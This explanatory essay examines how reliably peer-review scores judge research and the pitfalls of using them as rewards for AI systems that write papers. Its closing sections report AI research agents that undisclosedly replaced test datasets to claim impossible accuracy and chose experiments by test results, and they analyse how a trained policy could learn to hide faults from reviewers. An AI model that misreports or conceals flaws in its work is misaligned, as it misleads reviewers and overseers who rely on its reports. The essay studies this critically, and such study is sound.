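Grant reviewers have a harder task than paper reviewers, because they judge research that nobody has done yet. Their scores may be a better guide to AI systems that propose ideas than to ones that write finished papers.

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 research project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. Grants with better scores tended to have better outcomes, even after controlling for the investigator's publications, previous grants, institution and career stage. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

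*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. (A lower percentile is better, and the NIH seldom funds anything above the 20th.) The scores explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, a funder choosing by score would pick the more cited one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

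These results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' regression, each one-point increase in percentile went with an average of 9.6 fewer citations. That would add up to about 160 citations between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, a large difference given that half the grants had fewer than 128. Scores explain so little of the variance because citations differ enormously from grant to grant. The score barely helps a funder choose between two proposals, but a training procedure that makes thousands of comparisons could still detect the average trend.

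Reviewers also recognised some of the very best grants, which a simple pass mark would not do. Grants with percentiles of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. The scores were least useful between percentiles 3 and 20, where Fang and colleagues found that they did little to distinguish one grant from another.

Range restriction is especially severe for grants, because rejected projects usually have no results to measure. For this reason, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that correlations among funded grants are not valid tests of peer review. Wang describes a rare exception, in which one NIH institute used extra money from the US government's 2009 stimulus to fund 165 grants that had missed the usual cut-off. Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between these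 and 458 regular grants. This suggests that scores near the cut-off distinguish little between grants, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

The best-known result for journals is weaker evidence that reviewers miss the best work than it first appears. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. All of the 14 most cited had been rejected by at least one of the journals, but editors had rejected 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Editors rejected 772 of the 1,008 manuscripts (77%) this way, and at that rate they would have rejected about 11 of any 14. Where reviewers did give scores, lower scores went with fewer citations.

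Economics journals provide some evidence that reviewers can recognise top papers. Matt Clancy's *What does peer review know* describes a study by Card and DellaVigna in which papers with better reviewer recommendations were more likely to be among a journal's 2% most cited. Among rejected papers, those with better reviews also received more citations later.

### Paying for every point or only up to a pass mark

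The evidence fits a relationship between score and quality that flattens towards the top better than one that ends at the acceptance threshold. A developer can build this into the reward in at least two ways. One is a pass mark, which gives the same reward to every paper above a chosen score and none to the rest. The other is a reward that rises with the score up to a chosen point and then stays constant.

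Suppose an AI system writes three papers, and a reward model rates them 3 (a clear rejection), 6 (marginally above the threshold) and 8 (a clear acceptance) on the 2014 NeurIPS scale. The table shows each paper's reward and, in brackets, $A_j$, which is how strongly group relative policy optimisation would encourage similar papers, or discourage them if $A_j$ is negative.

| Reward | Paper rated 3 | Paper rated 6 | Paper rated 8 |
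|---|---|---|---|
| Every point counts | 3 (−1.30) | 6 (+0.16) | 8 (+1.14) |
| Pass mark at 6 | 0 (−1.41) | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.71) |
| Levels off at 6 | 3 (−1.41) | 6 (+0.71) | 6 (+0.71) |

When the reward rises with every point of the score, training hardly encourages the paper rated 6 and strongly encourages whatever distinguishes the paper rated 8. That is desirable if the paper rated 8 is really better, but otherwise the policy learns from luck or a shared bias. The other two rewards treat the papers rated 6 and 8 as equally good and mainly teach the policy to avoid writing papers like the one rated 3.

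The pass mark and the levelling reward differ when papers fail. If the ratings were 2, 4 and 5, a pass mark would give all three papers zero and the policy would learn nothing, which is a serious problem early in training. A levelling reward would still favour the 5. If the ratings were 6, 7 and 8, the policy would learn nothing from either reward. With a reward that counts every point, the policy can learn whenever the ratings differ. But because the method divides by the standard deviation within the group, ratings of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 have exactly the same effect on the policy as ratings of 6, 7 and 8. Tiny differences in a reward model's predictions near the top of the scale can therefore have a large effect on training.

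When the scores come from human reviewers, rewarding a paper only for reaching a pass mark still favors better papers, even among those above the mark. The variances that Lawrence gives for 2014 imply that one reviewer's rating varies around a paper's common quality with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. A paper with a common quality of 8 would then get a 6 or higher from 98% of reviewers, compared with 66% for a paper at 6 and 2% for one at 3. With a pass mark of 6, the better paper therefore gets a higher reward on average. If a reward model always gives the same text the same score, the policy gains nothing by exceeding the mark.

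In best-of-n selection, a pass mark leaves the developer with several acceptable candidates and no way to choose between them. Fang and colleagues suggest that funders in this position could identify the top 20% of proposals and draw lots, which would also save reviewers' time. A developer with a trained reward model saves almost nothing by ignoring differences in score above the pass mark, and a lottery would discard whatever weak information those differences contain. Ignoring them makes more sense if the system has probably found ways to raise its score without improving the research.

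The 2021 results also suggest where to set the cut-off. The committees' improvement on chance was the same at acceptance rates of 23% and 34%, but lower at 16% and much lower at 3%. A cut-off at or somewhat below the conference's usual threshold therefore falls where reviewers agree most. Yu and colleagues' cut-off of 5.5 for research ideas was close to that threshold.

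## One overall recommendation or separate scores for each criterion

A reviewer combines several judgements into an overall rating. Two reviewers can agree about every strength and weakness of two papers and still rank them in opposite orders, because they weight the criteria differently.

ICLR asks reviewers to score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). According to the form in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024), soundness includes whether the evidence supports the central claims, and contribution means what the paper adds to its research area. Suppose paper A is a careful study with a modest result, and paper B has a bold idea but weak experiments.

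| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 4 | 2 |
| Presentation | 4 | 3 |
| Contribution | 2 | 4 |
| Average weighted 50% soundness, 20% presentation, 30% contribution | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Average weighted 20% soundness, 10% presentation, 70% contribution | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Paper B scores higher than paper A when the weight on contribution exceeds the weight on soundness plus half the weight on presentation. If a training run compared these two papers, weights that favour A would push the policy towards careful, modest studies, and weights that favour B would push it towards bold, poorly tested ideas.

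### How reviewers weigh the criteria

Commensuration means converting different qualities into a single measure, as prices do. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that this step can introduce bias of its own. Reviewers may weigh the criteria idiosyncratically, or change their weightings out of prejudice against an applicant. Lee focuses mainly on a third possibility, that many reviewers' weightings collectively work against the goals of science. Idiosyncratic weightings add random error to a reward signal, but if most reviewers give novelty too little weight, they add a shared bias.

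Lee's main evidence about grants is a regression on 32,546 applications to the NIH in 2010. With the other criterion scores held constant, a one-point change in the score for approach (the methods) was associated with a change of 6.7 points in the overall impact score, compared with only 1.4 for innovation. Lee notes that these numbers look impossible on a nine-point scale, but the NIH multiplies average impact scores by ten, so they probably mean 0.67 and 0.14 of a point on that scale. Innovative proposals may also lose points for approach, since NIH reviewers in one survey linked innovation with unproven methods.

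In 2025 the NIH moved most research grants to a simplified framework. Reviewers now give one score for importance, which covers both significance and innovation, and another for rigour and feasibility. They judge whether the applicants' expertise and resources are sufficient, without scoring them. Reviewers have fewer scores to weigh, but they still decide how to combine them into an overall impact score. Innovation no longer has its own score, so it is harder to see how much it affects the overall one.

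It is hard to tell reviewers how to combine the criteria. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, describe an attempt at AAAI 2013, a large AI conference whose chairs wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers over safe ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6 and were told to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on one criterion and no 1 on any, so a clearly written but boring paper could qualify. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, uses social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual judgements, to argue that grant reviewers often can't avoid commensuration bias.

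At machine learning conferences, contribution seems to matter most to the overall rating. Kargaran and colleagues found that overall ratings at ICLR correlated most strongly with contribution scores, followed by soundness scores. They also had GPT-4o classify the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers. Complaints about novelty and contribution were the best predictor of the rating, ahead of complaints about experiments.

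None of this proves that reviewers score contribution first and then derive the rating from it, since a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may give it a low contribution score to match. Reviewers also seem to adjust the overall rating separately from the other scores. After authors replied at ICLR 2025, reviewers raised the rating in 10,728 reviews and left every other score unchanged in about 72% of these. A developer who trains on final ICLR data therefore gets many reviews in which only the overall rating reflects the discussion.

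### Learning a common mapping from reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the community's way of combining criteria from the reviews themselves. They assume only that a higher criterion score never lowers the recommendation. Let $x_{ia}$ be the criterion scores that reviewer *i* gives paper *a*, and $y_{ia}$ the same reviewer's overall recommendation. Among all functions *f* that satisfy the assumption, the method picks the one that minimises

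$$L(p,q)=\left\{\sum_i\left[\sum_{a\in P(i)}\left|y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})\right|^p\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

where *P(i)* is the set of papers that reviewer *i* read. A higher *p* penalises large errors more heavily within one reviewer's set of papers, and a higher *q* gives more weight to reviewers whom the function fits badly. The method then replaces each recommendation with $f(x_{ia})$, so that two reviews with identical criterion scores get identical recommendations.

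Noothigattu and colleagues had no correct answer to tune *p* and *q* against, so they chose them by setting three requirements. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function must return that recommendation. If one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's position by position, its result must be at least as high too. Reviewers must not be able to pull the result towards their own opinions by misreporting them. They proved that only *p* = *q* = 1 meets all three requirements.

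With *p* = *q* = 1, the loss is the sum of the absolute errors. If reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores, the function returns the median of their recommendations. Exaggerating a recommendation that is already above the median doesn't change the result. With *p* = *q* = 2, the function returns the average. If two reviewers recommend 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting a 2.

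Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear influence on the recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad. When they ranked papers by the new recommendations and accepted as many as the conference had, 79.2% of their choices matched the real ones, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have changed. Differences in weighting don't account for all of these changes, because the real decisions also reflected discussion and the chairs' judgement.

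In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) object that the median discards too much. Recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 give the same result as 8, 8, 9 and 8. That would be a serious flaw in a reward, because the 3 may come from the only reviewer who found a fatal error. They also point out that the proof assumes all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores. Without that assumption, a tiny misreport or a tiny change in the data can change the result a lot. Strategic misreporting matters less to a developer who trains on old reviews, since those reviewers weren't trying to influence the reward model. Such a developer could reasonably use squared errors instead.

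*Learning What Evaluators Value* applies a related method to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026. It compares each review's actual rating with the rating the community's mapping gives for the same criterion scores, and treats the difference as commensuration bias. Contribution was again by far the most predictive criterion. Removing the differences would have changed nearly 16% of decisions in a simplified model of acceptance. That figure may overstate the effect of inconsistent weighting. Criterion scores are whole numbers from 1 to 4, so a contribution that just deserves a 3 and one that nearly deserves a 4 get the same score, although they may merit different ratings. Some of the difference will also come from reviewers who are harsh or generous overall.

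The same paper uses reviews of ICLR 2024 papers to compare how people and language models combine criteria into an overall rating. The best-fitting mapping had a root mean square error of about 1.1 points for human reviewers, about the same for Llama 3.1 70B, and only 0.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore combined the criteria much more consistently than the reviewers did, but its mapping differed from theirs by about one point, and Llama's differed by 2.3 points. These figures include differences in both weighting and overall generosity, but only the weighting would affect which of two papers gets the higher reward. Both models are now old.

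A learned mapping makes the reward more consistent, but it treats whatever most reviewers do as correct. If they all give innovation too little weight, the mapping will too. It also can't correct bias in the criterion scores. *NIH Peer Review* reports that criterion scores completely account for racial disparities in the NIH's overall impact scores, so correcting the weights alone would not have removed those disparities.

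### What separate scores showed at NeurIPS 2014

NeurIPS 2014 reviewers gave an impact score and a confidence score in addition to the overall rating. The impact score was 2 for work different enough from typical submissions to have a potentially major impact on part of the community, and 1 for work that was incremental, even if technically correct. The confidence score ran from 1, an educated guess, to 5, absolute certainty. Cortes and Lawrence compared all three scores with the citations of accepted papers seven years later. They also compared the scores that two committees gave to the same submissions.

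| Score | Correlation with citations | Correlation between committees |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Impact | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The committees agreed most on the overall rating, the score least correlated with citations. Disagreement between reviewers also lowers the other two scores' correlations with citations. Dividing each score's correlation with citations by the square root of its correlation between committees gives a rough estimate of what the correlation with citations would be with many more reviews: 0.07 for the overall rating, 0.31 for impact and 0.40 for confidence. However, the impact score's advantage over the overall rating is uncertain. Before this adjustment the gap was 0.11, which could be due to chance because the standard errors are about 0.05.

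Oddly, confidence predicts citations best, even though it is supposed to describe the reviewer and not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. The review form offers some support for this, because its description of the lowest confidence score includes papers that were "extremely difficult to understand". Topic could also explain the link, because a paper in a popular area has more potential citers and is more likely to get a reviewer who knows the literature.

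Later evidence is inconclusive. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) finds that ICLR and NeurIPS reviewers who mention clarity more often are slightly less confident. That would fit the theory if they mostly mention clarity to complain about it. But reviewers who don't know an area well may comment on the writing because they have less to say about the research.

Reviewer confidence would be a bad reward in any case. In Kargaran and colleagues' data from ICLR, it averaged 3.58 for papers accepted as talks and 3.81 for withdrawn papers, and more confident reviewers tended to give lower ratings. A policy could therefore raise confidence by writing papers that reviewers are sure are bad. Confidence is more useful for deciding how much to trust a review. In *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025), the correlation between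 two reviewers' ratings of the same ICLR 2023 paper rose from 0.24 at a confidence of 2 to 0.49 at a confidence of 5. But only 10% of reviewers reported a 5, and giving them more weight would also give more weight to critical reviews.

### Separate rewards for research ideas

Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained language models to propose research ideas using separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness (the chance that the idea will improve results). Each idea consists of a method and an experiment plan. They trained the three reward models on papers and reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024.

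Only some of the labels came directly from reviewers.

| Label | Source |
|---|---|
| Novelty, 2023 | Reviewers' own scores |
| Novelty, 2024 | Llama 3, from the abstract, related work and review comments |
| Feasibility, both years | Llama 3, mainly from the method and experimental setup, with review comments |
| Effectiveness, both years | Llama 3, mainly from the experimental results, with review comments |

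Only the novelty scores from 2023 can have been assigned manually, although an appendix describes the data as manually scored. A language model produced the other labels from the paper and its reviews, so they may combine the reviewers' biases with the model's. The effectiveness reward model also has a hard task, because its labels depend on experimental results and it has to predict those labels from an untested idea.

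During reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained a controller for each criterion, which is a learned adjustment to the model's internal activations. If *M* is the activation at some layer, the adjusted version is

$$M' = M+\epsilon_n W_nM+\epsilon_f W_fM+\epsilon_e W_eM$$

The matrices *W* are learned, and each $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the model favours novelty, feasibility or effectiveness. A user can change the $\epsilon$ values without retraining. In the dynamic version, a small neural network sets them for each sentence, so the model can emphasise novelty in the method and feasibility in the experiment plan.

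GPT-4 scored the ideas from each version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as follows.

| Controllers in use | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Novelty | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Effectiveness | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| All, fixed strengths | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| All, dynamic strengths | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

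Each controller improved the criterion it was trained on, sometimes while lowering scores on the others. Optimising feasibility alone lowered the overall score. In another test, raising the novelty controller's strength from 1 to 4 increased novelty from 6.4 to 7.3 but reduced feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. A single overall reward would have hidden this trade-off.

Fifteen human experts confirmed part of the improvement when they rated ideas based on 30 papers, with three experts per idea. The dynamic version scored higher than the version without controllers on novelty (5.7 against 5.2), feasibility (6.4 against 5.7) and overall quality (5.8 against 5.4), but not on effectiveness (5.4 against 5.5). The experts spent about three minutes on each evaluation and nobody carried out the ideas, so the higher scores show only that the ideas looked better to the experts.

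Li and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with the experts' average scores on 90 ideas. The correlations were 0.74 for novelty, 0.83 for feasibility and 0.77 for effectiveness. These are encouraging given the source of the labels, but three versions of the system that differed in quality generated the ideas, which makes them easier to rank than ideas from the same policy.

The paper gives two arguments against training on a weighted sum of the three rewards. The first is that rewards can cancel out, so if a change to the model would raise feasibility by exactly as much as it lowers novelty, a sum with equal weights gives no reason to make the change or avoid it. This is a weak objection, because someone who values the two equally should be indifferent. The second is that maximising a weighted sum can never find some good compromises, whatever fixed weights are used. That is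 true in general, but the experiment doesn't establish that the controllers find such compromises. The experiment also doesn't include a policy trained on reviewers' overall ratings, so it can't show that separate rewards work better than a single one.

### Advantages and costs of separate rewards

The best argument for separate scores is that a developer can see what is improving. If a policy's overall reward rises, the cause could be better experiments or better prose, and separate scores can help the developer tell which. The developer can also change the weights without collecting new reviews. Cortes and Lawrence recommend something similar for conferences, with reviewers scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and the programme committee agreeing on how to combine the scores.

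Separate scores only work as rewards if they measure different things. At ICLR, papers accepted as talks scored higher than rejected ones on all three criteria, by 0.70 points on soundness, 0.64 on presentation and 0.86 on contribution, according to Kargaran and colleagues. This may be because good researchers do everything well. But reviewers may also form a general impression of a paper and let it influence every score, in which case a reward model for soundness would partly measure how much they liked the paper.

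Even without such an influence, correlated scores make it hard to learn what distinguishes one criterion from another. Suppose the average scores for soundness and presentation each have a reliability of *R*, vary equally and correlate with each other at *c*. If reviewers' errors on the two are independent, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$R_{\text{diff}}=\frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

With *R* = 0.55, as for the overall rating in 2014, and *c* = 0.4, this is only 0.25. With *c* = 0.5, it falls to 0.10. Scores that separate good papers from bad ones reasonably well may therefore be a very poor guide to whether a particular paper is stronger on soundness than on writing.

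Some criteria are also noisier than the overall rating. The 2014 committees agreed much less about impact than about the overall rating, and the experts in *LDC* agreed less about novelty (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about feasibility (0.70). Impact and novelty are close to what reviewers call contribution, which counts most towards the overall rating, so a single rating still includes the noise in those judgements but hides it.

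A policy can exploit any fixed weighting by improving whichever criterion is easiest to improve. With the first set of weights in the example above, one extra point for presentation raises the reward as much as 0.4 extra points for soundness. If rewriting a paper is easier than running new experiments, the policy will learn to rewrite. The AAAI rule would be even easier to exploit, because one high score was enough as long as no other score was terrible.

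A developer could instead reward only the lowest criterion score, so that good writing can't make up for bad experiments. Papers A and B would then both get a 2, and the policy could raise its reward only by fixing the main weakness of each. But when scores are noisy, the lowest one is often lowest only by chance. This rule would therefore need more reviews per paper than a weighted average does, or a more accurate reward model.

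## How closely reviewers check claims, code and supplementary material

A soundness score can reflect only the faults a reviewer notices. If reviewers rarely open the code, a policy trained on their scores gains little by writing correct code, however much weight the developer puts on soundness. The best evidence on what reviewers notice comes from medicine, where researchers have sent reviewers papers with deliberate errors.

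### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious drug trial report with ten major errors and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The same year, Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest experiment, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and recruited 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

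| Test paper | Reviews | Major errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| General medical journal, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| *BMJ*, first paper | 418–522 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| *BMJ*, second paper | 418–522 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ*, third paper | 418–522 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

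Planted errors could be harder or easier to spot than natural ones, and evidence from real papers is mixed. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress followed 12 articles through the *BMJ*'s process and concluded that the process was effective at detecting study errors. But it assessed editors, reviewers and authors' responses together, so it is weak evidence of what a single reviewer catches.

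Reviewers differ a lot in thoroughness. On the first *BMJ* paper, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4.

Some errors are also much easier to find than others, which matters more for a reward signal. Suppose 70% of reviewers would notice each of three errors, but only 10% would notice each of six others. The average reviewer would find 30% of the nine errors, similar to the share found in the experiments. Four reviewers working independently would find about 56% between them, and 20 reviewers about 92%.

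Averaging the 20 reviewers' scores would still hide most of what they had found. If a share *p* of reviewers notice a fault and each takes off *d* points, the fault lowers the average rating by

$$p \times d$$

If 10% of reviewers notice a fatal error and each lowers their score by four points, the average falls by only 0.4 points. More reviews make the average more precise but don't increase the expected drop. Discussion can help, because the reviewer who found the error can tell the others, but a dataset of first-round scores won't reflect that correction.

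Reviewers who find more errors tend to judge a paper more harshly. Those who recommended accepting the fictitious drug trial had found 17% of its major errors, compared with 30% for those who asked for revisions and 39% for those who recommended rejection. Over 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation (a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments), while fewer than 40% of the others had. Some reviewers may have decided to reject first and then looked harder for reasons. Either way, a high score can mean that the paper has no serious faults or that the reviewer missed them.

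Training reviewers helps only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) first reported the *BMJ*'s randomised trial of a workshop and a self-taught course. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers did, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes open peer review. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect.

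Lack of time is one plausible reason. In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained ones 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Reading an 8,500-word paper once takes over half an hour, which leaves little more than an hour to think about it, check the literature and write the review, even if the reviewer ignores the supplementary files.

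### What machine learning conferences ask reviewers to check

Machine learning papers often put their proofs, hyperparameters and additional experiments in an appendix. ICLR lets authors attach appendices of any length but doesn't require reviewers to read them. NeurIPS calls correctness the primary criterion for theoretical papers. Its reviewers are "not expected to verify every line" of a proof, but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in the results.

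On the NeurIPS form's five-point confidence scale, reviewers can also choose 3, "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A developer who discards reviews with a confidence below 3 would therefore keep many from reviewers who had not worked through the proofs.

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe a programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 to make experiments easier to check. It had a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors complete on submission. These give readers more to inspect, but they don't oblige reviewers to inspect it. In its current guidelines, NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool and reminds them that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This is sensible, since a theoretical paper may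 have no code to release, but it also means that the checklist affects the score only if a reviewer chooses to act on it.

There is some evidence that hurried reviewers are more generous. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the deadline at NeurIPS 2014 were shorter, less confident and more favourable. Late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways, but the pattern fits the medical experiments, in which reviewers who found fewer errors were less likely to reject.

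Invented references are a useful test of basic checking, because a quick search usually exposes them. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or about 1% of the papers it had scanned. Authors may have added some of these while preparing the final version after review, and an invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. But reviewers who miss a fault this easy to verify are unlikely to have caught a subtle bug in the code.

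### Whether reviewers' criticisms are correct

A paper can also lose points for faults it doesn't have. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023, 62% written by reviewers and the rest by a language model. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether each criticism rested on correct premises and whether it cast serious doubt on one of the submission's main claims.

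GPT-5.4 judged only 27% of the criticisms to be both correct and serious. It judged another 28% correct but not serious. The remaining 45% were not necessarily all false, because they include criticisms the model was uncertain about. The figures combine human and AI criticisms, so the rates for human reviewers alone could be quite different. On a sample of 226 criticisms, the model agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 for correctness.

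In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

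The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who lists every criticism will include more trivial ones than a reviewer who reports only the best five. Even so, the best human reviewer of a *Nature*-family paper scored below 50%, which is worryingly low.

Kim and colleagues also found that a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. If all faults were equally visible and reviewers looked for them independently, the 25.8% overlap between human reviewers would mean that each finds about a quarter of a paper's faults. That is close to the results with planted errors, although many criticisms are matters of taste rather than faults.

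The AI reviewers had access to the supplementary files and to the code, which 74% of the papers included. The median paper had 18 code files, and one had 8,285. Kim and colleagues write that human reviewers often skip inspecting code for lack of time. In one example, a human reviewer of a physics paper suggested comparing another method and asked about possible applications. The AI reviewer found that the code passed a matrix to a solver without checking that the solver could handle it, and showed that the program failed on a small test case. One example is not enough to tell how often this happens, but a human reviewer with two hours would probably not have tried the test case.

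### Faults that the manuscript does not show

Even a reviewer with unlimited time can't find a fault that the paper conceals. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them.

Luo and colleagues invented a research problem that the underlying language models could not have seen before. A method had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. To catch cheating, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. No method can predict the flipped labels without cheating, so accuracy should not have exceeded 80% or 70%, respectively, except slightly by luck.

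An earlier version of Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), with the same title, lists the individual runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies above the ceiling in five of 20 runs, including three of 100%. It had replaced the dataset with a subset or a new dataset it had created, rather than training on the test data, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention the change. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. A reviewer would have seen a method that scored 100% on a problem where the best previous result was 80%.

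Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 also favoured experiments that happened to score well on the test data. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using other data and use the test data only once, to measure how well the chosen method works. Choosing by test results partly selects for luck, so the reported accuracy is too high. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal evaluator five experiments to choose from, first with the real test results and then with those results in reverse order. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results when the test results were real, but picked it 49% of the time when they were reversed. Agent Laboratory picked the best one 78.5% of the time with the real results and 43.5% with the reversed ones. A paper that reports only the chosen experiment looks the same whether or not the system chose it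 properly.

Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model could detect such faults when told what to look for. Half of the projects it examined were faulty. Given only the manuscript, it classified 53.7% of the projects correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 81.5% correctly. The 2025 version, which used a smaller set of faults, gives results for each.

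| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The design of the test explains part of the gap. Neither system leaked test data into training on its own, so Luo and colleagues planted that fault by editing the code and logs. Such an edit may leave no trace in the manuscript, in which case the manuscript alone gave the auditor no way to detect it. But the first and last faults in the table occurred naturally, and the auditor did little better than chance on those too. The auditor was also unreliable when it had the logs and code, wrongly flagging 30% of the clean projects in the 2025 version.

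The auditor was not a human reviewer. An experienced researcher might have been suspicious of a score of 100%, but could not have confirmed or ruled out the suspicion from the manuscript alone. A reward model that reads only the manuscript has the same limitation, and one that reads only the abstract, like the one Yu and colleagues trained, has even less information.

### Leaving the checks to later readers

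Defenders of peer review can reply that it was never meant to verify results. On this view, reviewers judge whether a paper is plausible and interesting enough to deserve attention, and researchers who later build on it find out whether it is right. This is efficient, because most papers have few readers and checking every one thoroughly would waste a lot of expert time. Some journal editors likewise hold that the institutions that employ researchers are responsible for the integrity of their research.

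The reply is a reasonable defence of reviewers but a much weaker defence of using review scores to train AI systems. It also doesn't fit what conferences and journals say they want. NeurIPS puts correctness first for theory, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which Ryu and colleagues cite, asks reviewers to assess whether the evidence supports the claims.

Reviewers can take most of what human authors report on trust, partly because later readers can expose fraud. A researcher who fabricates data may get a paper accepted but risks disgrace when someone fails to reproduce it. A policy, however, gets its reward as soon as the reward model scores the paper, so a fault discovered a year later has no effect on the policy unless the developer feeds the discovery back into training.

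Because the average penalty for a fault is *p* × *d*, the policy can raise its reward either by removing the fault or by making it harder for reviewers to notice, which lowers *p*. Both bring the same gain, and leaving an awkward detail out of the paper usually takes less work than repeating an experiment. The policy can learn to hide faults without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whichever papers scored well.

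Selection has a similar effect without any training. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy above the ceiling. If a developer produced four papers at that rate and kept the one with the highest reported accuracy, the chance of keeping one with an inflated result would be

$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because a reviewer's score depends on more than reported accuracy. But a fault can still be common among the papers a system submits even if it is uncommon among all the papers it writes.

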